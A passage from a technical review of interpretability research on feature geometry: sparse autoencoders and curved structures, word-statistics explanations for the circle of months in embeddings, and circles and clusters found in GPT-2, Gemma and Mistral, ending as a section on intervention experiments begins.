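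They list days of the week on a circle among the concepts that flat boundaries can't separate. But a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the others, so even a ReLU SAE could give each day its own latent, though it would lack a single latent for position on the circle.

### Curved structures in pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent circles and other curved structures. They use "capture" to mean that a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole structure and the latents' values change smoothly along it. In tiling, different latents cover different stretches of the structure. Tiling can be shattering, where the latents barely overlap, or dilution, where many redundant latents overlap and no small group is enough to represent the whole structure.

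They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The SAEs were wide, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. To find the structures, they wrote prompts that varied one quantity, such as the day, the year or the temperature. They then checked how well a limited number of latents could reconstruct each structure.

Reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents rose well above the number of dimensions each structure occupies, which Bhalla and colleagues interpret as dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others for the decade. Some of the extra latents may be needed simply because a ReLU latent can't be negative. Two latents can therefore reach only the wedge between their directions, and covering a whole circle takes at least three unless the bias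 shifts the circle.

Closeness between decoder directions was also a poor guide to which latents belonged together. Bhalla and colleagues compared nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The cosines between their decoder directions didn't reveal the three groups, but a measure of which latents fire together did. This makes sense because two latents that span a circle can be perpendicular. The test is small, but it shows that an SAE can obscure real structure as well as create the appearance of structure.

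They also proved that an ideal sparse decoder can capture a structure if certain conditions hold, including that no two directions in the dictionary are too close. For a circle, the largest cosine between any two directions must be below 1/3, so all directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. Twelve month latents spaced 30 degrees apart would violate this condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet understand well whether trained SAEs satisfy such conditions.

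### Separating the SAE's geometry from the model's

Hedging can also make the decoder directions of latents for unrelated features look similar. Suppose features 1 and 2 are independent, have perpendicular directions, and each have a latent. Feature 3 is perpendicular to both and has no latent, but it occurs with each of them as often as the two features in the first example occurred together. If each latent fires exactly when its own feature is present, both decoder columns contain 0.44 of e₃, and the cosine between them is 0.16 instead of 0. With five such missing features, the cosine is 0.50. An SAE could therefore show a cluster of related latents even if the model stores the features at right angles. Constructive interference in the model would also produce clusters of features that share a context, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the clusters alone.

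One way to check is to change the SAE and see whether the closeness remains. Overlap due to hedging should shrink as latents are added, while overlap due to splitting or absorption should grow. Another way is to compare types of SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues did this, the decoder directions matched only weakly, but the latents' activity along a given curved structure matched strongly. Agreement between SAEs is not proof, because they all benefit from exploiting the same correlations.

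Another check is to measure directions in the activations without an SAE, for example by subtracting the average activation for inputs without a feature from the average for inputs with it. In the two-feature example, this gives the same mixed direction as the single latent. To avoid this, the inputs need to differ only in the feature in question, as in the prompts that Bhalla and colleagues used for days and years. Even then, the word "December" may also activate features connected with Christmas.

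The clearest test would use a network whose feature directions are known, such as the word autoencoder. One could train an SAE on its middle layer and compare the angles between the SAE's latents with those in the autoencoder's weights. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their set-up as a benchmark for SAEs in future work. A useful control would keep the same passages but give each word its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Because the activations would contain no overlap between words, any clusters in the SAE's directions would come from the SAE and the word statistics.

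## Word statistics and word embeddings: why months form a circle

The autoencoder experiments did not explain why ordinary text contains a circle of months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a regularity in word counts. How often two months occur near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and much less on which months they are. January and February co-occur about as often as November and December do. The paper proves that this regularity produces a circle in word embeddings, then looks for the same shape in a language model.

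### What a word embedding learns

Word2vec, a well-known program for making word embeddings, goes through a text and gives each word a vector. It moves the vectors of words that often occur close together towards each other and pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart, so everything it learns comes from how often pairs of words co-occur. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that this training comes close to solving a matrix problem. Let Pᵢ be the share of the text that consists of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together in a short window. The matrix M has one entry for each pair of words:

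Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [ ½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ]

An entry is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, 0.67 when they co-occur twice as often, and −2 when they never do. Unless the association is very strong, the entry is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, a standard measure called pointwise mutual information.

Training looks for vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible, and the solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by M and changes only in size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If φₖ is the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and λₖ is its eigenvalue, then the k-th coordinate of word i is √λₖ φₖ(i). An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps the 1,000 strongest patterns. The procedure is much like PCA, with M in place of the covariance matrix. (Some eigenvalues of M are negative,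 and the formula then uses their absolute values.)

### Twelve months and their cosines

Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval a between them, counted around the year, and write it as C(a). Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table of months is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, multiply the table by a cosine that completes k cycles per year:

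Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = [ Σₐ C(a) cos(2πka/12) ] cos(2πki/12)

The right-hand side comes from writing j as i − a and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because C(a) equals C(−a). The bracket is the same for every month, so the cosine is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue, λₖ. A sine with k cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the patterns come in pairs. This holds for any function C, so how association fades with distance determines the size of each wave but not its shape.

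The pair with one cycle per year gives the circle. The squares of the twelve cosine values add up to 6, so the eigenvectors of length 1 are the cosine and the sine divided by √6. Month i then has the coordinates √(λ₁/6) cos(2πi/12) and √(λ₁/6) sin(2πi/12), which place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. The inner product of months i and j is

(λ₁/6) cos(2π(i − j)/12)

With λ₁ set to 1, this is the Gram matrix that a linear autoencoder with two dimensions learns for twelve features on a ring. For intervals of 0 to 6 months, its entries are 0.167, 0.144, 0.083, 0, −0.083, −0.144 and −0.167. Each row sums to zero, because every entry has an equal and opposite one six months away.

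The rows of M itself need not sum to zero. If months co-occur with one another more than chance predicts, the surplus goes into the remaining pattern, k = 0, which has the same value for every month. This pattern adds the same amount to all twelve vectors, so it moves the circle away from the origin without changing its shape. Karkada and colleagues subtract the average of the twelve vectors before running PCA, which removes exactly this component.

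For example, suppose a month has an association of 1 with itself, the association halves with every month of separation, and we add the contributions from both directions around the year.

| Cycles per year | Number of dimensions | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | removed |
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 10% |
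| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

The constant is the largest component here. January and July have an inner product of 0.03 before centring and −0.22 after. Two months that point in opposite directions on a plot may therefore have a slight positive association in the text.

### Ripples and open curves

The faster waves in the table explain the ripples that appear in plots of more than two components. The third component of the months completes two cycles per year, so the circle rises and falls twice, forming a saddle shape. The ripples are smaller than the circle because slower waves have larger eigenvalues when the association fades exponentially with distance. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as January 1, as a single word, and the 365 dates followed the predicted waves too.

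Historical years don't wrap around, since 1700 is not next to 2020. Their components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. If the association between years falls to 37 percent over half the range of years, the first component covers about 0.65 of a cycle and the second about 1.05. The first mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, while the second peaks in the middle and is low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch whose ends bend slightly inwards.

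A linear decoder can still recover the year from these waves, because a sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues show that the squared error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components, and they confirmed this on embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020.

### Tests on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The table for the months was close to circulant, and an exponential decay around the year fitted it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. The poor fit there matters little, because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

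They estimated the rate of decay from the counts, used it to predict the curves, and compared the predictions with Wikipedia embeddings and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve. The plots agree well with the theory, which predicts the relative sizes of the waves but not their overall scale. It misses the scale because its simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, while the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

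The match with the Wikipedia embeddings is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. Karkada and colleagues computed these embeddings from the eigenvectors of M, the same matrix the theory starts from, instead of training them with word2vec. The match confirms that the months' counts are nearly circulant, but it cannot confirm that training leads to this solution. Gemma is a more independent test because its developers trained it to predict text, and that training doesn't use M.

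The exceptions also make sense. "May" sits off the circle in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is usually a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes. In Gemma's later layers, it moves back towards its place on the circle if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. Gemma also gives similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it processes a year digit by digit.

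A model based only on the distances between the 48 contiguous US states predicts components that vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found such components in word embeddings, Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole sentences into vectors. The states are unevenly spaced, so there is no exact formula to test, and the agreement is qualitative.

In *Group-invariant statistics determine embedding geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for months on a much smaller text, 17 million words of Wikipedia. They averaged the entries of M for each interval and used the averages to predict the individual entries, with an R-squared of 0.87. They then predicted the months' positions in the first four dimensions, which contain the circle and the first ripple. Predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month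 labels. The shuffled score is well above zero partly because they rotated each plane to its best fit before comparing.

A perfectly circulant table would give the circle's two dimensions equal eigenvalues, but Storan and colleagues found 2.17 and 1.59, so the real circle is about 17 percent longer in one direction than the other. They kept "may" only where a nearby number or month suggested it meant the month. This filter favours uses near other months, but the average cosine was already 0.90 without it. Like Karkada and colleagues, they computed their embeddings directly from M.

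Storan and colleagues' main contribution is to extend the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, the co-occurrence of two chords stays nearly the same when both move up or down by the same interval, or when an inversion exchanges major and minor. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a traditional arrangement of keys, and the predicted positions of the 24 chords matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. On a sphere, functions called spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. They found these functions in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. The activations matched true positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled objects. Embeddings from four astronomy books scored 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they chose these four books from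 24 because the word counts in them correlated with positions in the sky, so the result shows only that some texts contain the pattern. It did not appear in the much larger Wikipedia sample.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle does not depend only on how often months co-occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of M to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the matrix unchanged. An embedding of all 25,000 words in 1,000 dimensions still placed the months around a circle in the right order. The inner products between months were also close to the original values of the erased entries.

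Co-occurrence with other words restored the information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. December and January stay close because both are associated with the same winter words. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year. Each seasonal word, including the name of each month, is most common around a particular point in the year, and the co-occurrence of any two such words depends on the time between their points. Adding unrelated yes-or-no attributes to the model, such as gender or number, leaves the circle intact in its own dimensions.

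The edit has so little effect because the entries of M are bounded. Each lies between -2 and 2, so erasing a twelve-by-twelve block shifts any eigenvalue by at most 24, while the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Suppose the entry for every pair of seasonal words is proportional to the cosine of the time between them, and we then set the entries between months to zero. With 10 other seasonal words spread evenly over the year, a two-dimensional embedding restores the cosine pattern among the months at 42 percent of its original strength. This rises to 82 percent with 100 such words and 98 percent with 1,000.

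Karkada and colleagues tested this with a small matrix that contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months again formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. They had chosen the seasonal words because their similarity to the month vectors varied strongly over the year, so it isn't surprising that these words produced a circle. The experiment on the full vocabulary is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

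The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but editing the matrix is a milder change. A sentence about a ski season from December to March still adds to the counts that link "ski" to both months. The result also depends on compression. A model with 25,000 dimensions and separate vectors for words and contexts could match the edited matrix exactly, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, it has to rely on patterns that many words share, and these patterns restore the associations between the months. Karkada and colleagues claim the result only for moderate numbers of dimensions.

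### Why the autoencoder loses its circle and the embedding keeps it

Both the compressing autoencoder and the word embedding turn cyclic co-occurrence into a circle, but for different reasons. The autoencoder only has to copy its input, so January and February no longer need to overlap once the latent size m approaches the number of features d. The embedding has to reproduce M, which has a large entry for January and February, so their vectors should overlap however many dimensions are available. Extra dimensions only make the match to M more exact.

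In the linear case, the difference between the two methods is how they weight the waves. PCA, and therefore a linear autoencoder, gives every wave it keeps the same weight. As it keeps more waves, the cosines begin to cancel, and all twelve patterns, including the constant, add up to the identity matrix. The embedding weights each wave by its eigenvalue, so the slow waves continue to dominate. The next table gives the cosine between neighbouring months for the earlier example, without the constant component, assuming both methods add the waves in the same order.

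| Components kept | Linear autoencoder | Word embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 11 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

With two components, the months have the same arrangement in the autoencoder and the embedding. With all eleven components, neighbouring months in the autoencoder are no closer together than any other pair, while in the embedding they still clearly overlap. A ReLU can make the autoencoder's circle disappear with fewer components, as it did in the ring experiment.

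So superposition isn't necessary for a circle, since the months in an embedding would overlap even with a dimension for every word.

Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry of representations depends largely on the data and not on the task or the architecture. The comparison with the autoencoder limits this claim to narrow layers, since in wide ones the task determines whether the circle remains. The circle could come from a shortage of space or from a training objective that rewards similarity between words that co-occur. The existing experiments can't separate these explanations because they all use narrow layers. The word autoencoders had far fewer dimensions than words, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Training otherwise similar language models of increasing width could separate them. As the models get wider, the cosines between neighbouring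 months should fall towards zero if the circle comes from a shortage of space, but level off above zero if it comes from the training objective.

### Does PCA turn any ordered data into waves?

Researchers in other fields have long known that PCA produces waves from smoothly varying data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience, in which PCA finds oscillating components in signals that are smooth or shifted in time, even if the signals don't oscillate. They warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components, so researchers can't infer from the components alone what produced them.

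The open arch of the years resembles a well-known shape called the horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses one in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives, where a method closely related to PCA placed the legislators along a curve. Psychologists had found the same shape decades earlier and called it the Guttman effect. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, discuss the gradients and waves that appear in maps of human gene frequencies. Simulated populations that simply exchange migrants with their neighbours produce similar patterns. In physics, Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, links waves to the principal components of systems that look the same from every point on a lattice.

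The derivation for the months mostly supports this objection. Any circulant table has the same eigenvectors, so finding sinusoids in the embeddings shows only that association depends on the interval between months. The ripples follow from the same table, so they are not further discoveries about how a model represents time. The shared shape of Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma is also less impressive, since any two systems in which neighbouring months are similar would probably have it. The relative sizes of the waves are more informative, because they depend on how quickly the association fades as the interval grows.

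But PCA isn't told the order of the months, so it can recover that order only if the vectors contain it. The shuffled labels and the number words show what happens when they don't. PCA also doesn't close the loop by itself, since an ordered sequence with two ends, such as the years, gives a horseshoe. The months form a closed circle because December is as close to January as to November. The researchers can check the main assumption without PCA by testing whether the entries of M depend only on the interval.

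Another version of the objection is that data collection can create the smoothness. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped response, but small timing differences between recording sessions shift some of the responses. The analysis then finds several components where there is only one, and the extra ones resemble waves. Counting words in a window could have a similar effect on the months if writers often listed them in calendar order, because the window gives nearby words more weight. Such lists probably contribute to the month-to-month counts, but they cannot fully explain the circle, because seasonal words still produced it after Karkada and colleagues erased those counts.

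The objection is therefore strongest against inferences that go beyond the statistics, such as the claim that a model learned the circle in order to calculate dates. Smooth co-occurrence would produce the same circle in a model that never used it for calculation.

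## Circles and clusters observed in trained language models

Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B by examining the model's activations for the names of the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, started from SAEs instead. They grouped latents that point in similar directions, without using any information about what the latents meant, and some of the groups held days, months and years in order.

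### Searching for circles with an SAE

Researchers usually treat each SAE latent as one feature with one direction. Engels and colleagues asked whether some features need two or more dimensions. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds are parts that don't occur together. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's position on one axis limits where it can be on the other, and most points have nonzero values on both.

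They first compute the cosine between every pair of decoder directions and use it to sort the latents into groups. They then run the SAE on the model's activations with every latent outside one group set to zero, which gives the part of each activation that the group accounts for. They run PCA on these partial reconstructions and look for shapes by eye or with numerical tests.

A circle should show up as a group of latents because of the sparsity penalty. Two latents could cover a quarter of a circle, but both would have to be active at nearly every point. The penalty is lower when many latents each respond to a short stretch, and latents for neighbouring stretches point in similar directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* describes a similar result in an experiment on synthetic doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips, where no single latent covers a whole curved shape but a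 group of them can reconstruct it. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to which latents belong together, so a search that groups latents this way can miss structures that are there.

Engels and colleagues found ordered circles for the days of the week and the months in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, along with a curved arrangement for the years of the twentieth century. They found the circles for days and months again in Mistral 7B. The circles mostly appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the group of features is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

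The plots show the components with the clearest circles, and a search through enough components will turn up a few striking plots by chance. But chance is unlikely to produce the calendar order, because seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders and twelve months in about 20 million, ignoring rotations and reflections.

### Two tests for irreducible features

The first test measures independence. For every rotation of a two-dimensional plot, Engels and colleagues estimated how much information a point's position on one axis gives about its position on the other. The lowest value is the separability index, which is 0 if the two positions are independent at some rotation. The days of the week in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits, close to the 1 bit of information in the result of a fair coin flip.

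The other test finds the straight line with the most points close to it, counting a point as close if it is within a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. The share of points that are close is the mixture index. If two parts are never active together, the points lie on two lines, and one of those lines captures at least half of them. The days scored 0.475, which is lower than typical groups but not very low. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 2/7, or about 0.29, since a line can pass through only two corners. The real points are less evenly spread than the picture of a ring suggests, perhaps because some days are more common than others and because the group also responds to words that aren't days.

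Engels and colleagues combined the two scores to rank 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2. The group for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. When they combined the scores differently, the months group fell to 105th, while the other two hardly moved. The tests can therefore narrow a search for circles, but they don't single them out, and many of the groups that scored as well have no known interpretation.

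The circles also appear without an SAE, which rules out the SAE as their source. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B short calendar problems, such as asking which day comes two days after Monday, and ran PCA on the activations at the name of the day or month. In many layers, the first two components formed a circle in calendar order. This is weaker evidence of how prominent the circle is in ordinary text, because the prompts differed only in the starting day or month and the number to add, leaving little other variation for the main components to capture.

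In most of these plots the points sit at the corners of a heptagon or a dodecagon, with nothing between them. To test whether the model can represent anything in these gaps, Engels and colleagues took the plane of the seven day names in layer 30 of Mistral 7B and plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" on it. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. The model can evidently represent times between the corners, as expected if it had a continuous scale for the time of the week. But a model with seven separate day features could give the same plot if "very late on Monday" also partly activated the Tuesday feature.

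### Distances and ripples

A circle in the right order may still have the wrong spacing. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, worked out when distances along such a curve match distances in the world. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between two representations depends only on the distance d between the values, and they write it as g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two representations is 2 − 2g(d²). Since g(0) is 1, this is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small, so

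distance between representations ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

The factor is the same everywhere on the curve, so adding up many small steps gives a length along the curve that is proportional to the real distance, even if the curve bends through several dimensions. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points may not be proportional to the real distance.

Modell and colleagues measured length along a curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the links on the shortest route. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. The lengths did not match the gaps in calendar time, because recent years were further apart on the curve. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, the correlation between distances along the curve and distances on the new scale rose to 0.99.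 On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

They chose the new scale after the ordinary one had failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. A model released later would test the formula better. The result also limits how well the simplest theory of word statistics can fit the years. If the association between two years depended only on the gap between them, every step along the full curve would be the same length.

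Modell and colleagues studied the 365 dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers. Calendar distance matched distances in the representation well, with a correlation of 0.97. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the fit was weaker. In both cases, they kept only a few principal components of the embeddings. The discarded components also had clear structure, so these distances describe only part of each representation.

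Modell and colleagues also replotted the days and months in Mistral 7B, scaling every point to length 1 and showing three components. The points form the familiar circles when seen from above, but the curve also rises and falls when seen from the side. Karkada and colleagues derive these ripples from word counts, while Modell and colleagues propose a computational reason for them. The next layer of a model takes in its input largely through weighted sums, and a weighted sum can produce only one wave per year from a flat circle of months. A quantity that peaks in both spring and autumn needs a component with two waves. The plots fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require evidence that the model uses the third component.

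### From neighbourhoods to measured clusters

Clusters were found before circles. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), both groups made UMAP maps of the decoder directions and noticed neighbourhoods of related latents. These maps, like those of the word autoencoder, are hard to judge by eye.

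Li and colleagues therefore tested whether latents that fire in the same passages also point in similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. For every stretch of 256 tokens, they recorded which latents fired. Their best measure of association was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two latents each fire in a fraction p of the stretches and both fire in a fraction q, then

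φ = (q − p²) / (p − p²)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the values used earlier for two correlated features, φ is 0.44.

They sorted the latents into groups, which they call lobes, using only these associations. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose was split between a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for scientific papers. They then grouped the latents again by the cosines between their decoder directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. As another check, they trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction.

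The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels, and the classifier beat random directions by 74 standard deviations. The link undoubtedly exists, but it could still be weak, because with 16,000 latents, shuffled groups agree so little that even a small real agreement is many standard deviations above chance. By a rough calculation for two lobes of equal size, an agreement of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be 954 standard deviations above chance.

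Li and colleagues tried five measures of association, and the phi coefficient predicted the directions best. This gives some support to an explanation based on correlation, since correlations determine the overlaps in a linear autoencoder. However, an SAE can also bring directions closer together by mixing correlated features, and Li and colleagues didn't separate the SAE's contribution from the model's. They say they haven't explained why the structure forms.

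Their results at other scales are less useful for comparison with small autoencoders. They looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen, and at first found mostly noise among the SAE directions. In the model's early activations, differences in word length had obscured the pattern. It became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis removed such irrelevant differences. But this method uses labels for which word pairs belong together and finds the directions that best separate the groups, so some improvement was to be expected.

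The overall spread of the directions differs from what PCA would give. Li and colleagues found that the variance of the decoder directions falls off as a power of the component's rank. In layer 12, the largest component has about nine times the variance of the hundredth, compared with about three times in the first layer. In this respect the SAE directions look more like word embeddings, which also show such a decline, than like the weights of a linear autoencoder without weight decay, which spreads its feature directions evenly. The comparison is loose because SAE directions normally all have the same length and several of them can split one feature between them.

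### Whether superposition can account for the geometry

The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* uses a thought experiment to argue that feature directions contain information missing from a list of the features and when they are active. Suppose a researcher has a complete list of this kind for one layer and gives it to a colleague without the directions. The colleague builds a copy of the layer with nearly perpendicular directions chosen at random. The copy has the right features, but the days of the week are no longer in order, and related features are no longer neighbours. The post argues that a model could do less with this copy than with the original layer.

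The post suggests that far more of this structure exists than anyone has seen. A circle lies in a plane and is easy to plot, and researchers already knew that small networks trained on modular addition use circles. They may have found circles because those were the shapes they could recognize.

A co-author on the circles paper replied that they had plotted 500 of the 1,000 groups for GPT-2 small and looked at about 2,000 for Mistral 7B. Only the days and the months stood out clearly in Mistral, so interesting geometry did not seem to be everywhere, at least in those models and with those methods. The published paper says that its authors may have failed to interpret some groups, that the remaining structures may have more than two dimensions, that the grouping may be too weak, or that there may not be many such structures to find.

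The search is evidence against the idea that tidy, readable shapes are common. It has less bearing on the rest of the post's argument, which also relies on the maps of related latents and on feature splitting. Both can show that directions carry meaning even if no one finds a circle.

According to the same reply, grouping latents by how often they fire together produced nothing interesting. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found the lobes that way. The results may differ because the counts were made over different lengths of text. "Monday" and "Tuesday" never occupy the same token but often share a paragraph, so their latents could look unrelated when counted by token but closely related when counted by paragraph.

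Prieto and colleagues offer a different answer to the post. If compression can arrange twelve one-dimensional month features in a circle, the placement of the directions may follow from the correlations between the features. The post's author had considered a description that lists the features and their correlations, but doubted that a huge table of correlations would count as understanding. Prieto and colleagues add a rule for deriving the directions from the table, but it is exact only for linear autoencoders, and no such rule exists yet for a language model. Researchers could look for one by using the co-occurrence of some latents to predict the individual angles between them, then checking the prediction on others. Li and colleagues showed only that the groups roughly agree.

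The tests for irreducible features can't distinguish a two-dimensional feature from several compressed one-dimensional ones. Both tests measure the shape of a cloud of points. Seven separate day features whose directions a network has compressed into a plane can produce the same heptagon as a single feature for the time of the week, and so the same scores.

### Small and large networks side by side

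| Shape | Small autoencoders | Language models | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Months in order, in invented data with a tight bottleneck and in Wikipedia text | Days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B | Autoencoders: Gram matrix, PCA on weights. Language models: PCA on activations, separability and mixture indices |
| Clusters | Words grouped by topic, most clearly with few dimensions or strong weight decay | SAE latents grouped by topic and type of document | Autoencoders: UMAP, judged by eye. Language models: UMAP, then agreement between co-occurrence and direction |
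| Polygons | Opposed pairs, triangles and pentagons of independent features | Days near the corners of a heptagon and months near those of a dodecagon, in calendar order | Autoencoders: Gram matrix, fraction of a dimension per feature. Language models: PCA plots |
| Ripples | Faster waves in linear networks with more dimensions, and in the text data | Circles in Mistral 7B that weave through a third component, and a winding curve of years in GPT-2 small | PCA with three or more components in both |

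The days of the week form a heptagon in language models, with seven points arranged in a meaningful order around a circle. This differs from the pentagons in small autoencoders, which pack unrelated features together in an arbitrary order.

The search by Engels and colleagues would probably have missed the other kind of polygon, so their results don't show that language models lack it. They grouped latents with high cosine similarity, but the cosines within an opposed pair or a triangle are negative, so these features would end up in different groups. Even in the same group, independent features that are rarely active together would score as reducible. A search for strongly negative cosines between unrelated latents would be a fairer test.

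The circles and ripples in language models closely resemble those in the small autoencoder, but the plots show different things. Prieto and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's weights, where each month has a single direction. The language model studies plotted activations, where each point is one occurrence of a word in context. Activations can form a circle even if the feature directions don't overlap. Suppose a model gives the twelve months perpendicular directions, but the word "January" also activates December and February at half strength, November and March at a quarter, and so on around the year. If the other months follow the same pattern, the activations for "January" and "February" have a cosine of 0.80, and PCA shows the months in a perfect circle. The SAE directions are close together, which is some evidence that the features themselves overlap, but it isn't conclusive because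 SAEs introduce distortions.

For the clusters, by contrast, the evidence from the language model is statistical, while the evidence from the autoencoder is a series of maps. The test of Li and colleagues would be straightforward to run on the word autoencoder, because both the co-occurrences and the directions are known. If the agreement between them fell as the latent size grew and rose again with weight decay, the result would confirm what the maps seem to show and measure both kinds of network on the same scale.

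The networks also learn different tasks. A language model predicts the next word, and mostly the same things follow "January" and "February", such as a day, a year or a comma. Similar activations for the two months can therefore help the model predict, even when it has enough dimensions to represent them separately. The same is true of a word embedding, but not of the autoencoder.

The effect of weight decay is the hardest part of the comparison to extend to language models, because Prieto and colleagues tested it only in small networks built for their own tasks. One could test it directly by training two language models that differ only in weight decay, fitting SAEs with identical settings to both, and comparing how well feature co-occurrence agrees with feature direction in each.

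Most of the evidence also comes from small or old models. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes structured geometry as common to all kinds of models, but for the geometry of days and months it cites three papers: Engels et al., Modell et al. and Karkada et al. The text-generating models in those papers have at most about 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so applying the findings to the leading models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

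## Intervention experiments: whether networks compute with the circles

A language model may calculate with its circle of months, for example to work out that four months after November is March, or the circle may be only a by-product of compression. A plot of the activations can't distinguish between these possibilities. Neither can a probe, a simple function trained to read a quantity from the activations, because it shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it.

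GPT-2 small has circles for the days and the months, but it can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, while guessing would give about 7 and 12.

To find out whether a model uses a circle, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the answer. In the simplest version, they run the model on "Two days from Monday is" and, at one layer, move the activation for "Monday" around the circle to the position of Thursday. They leave everything else unchanged and let the model finish. If the later layers use the circle, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. That specific change is better evidence than just any wrong answer, because almost any damage to an activation can produce a wrong answer but would rarely produce Saturday.

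### Moving the day around the circle

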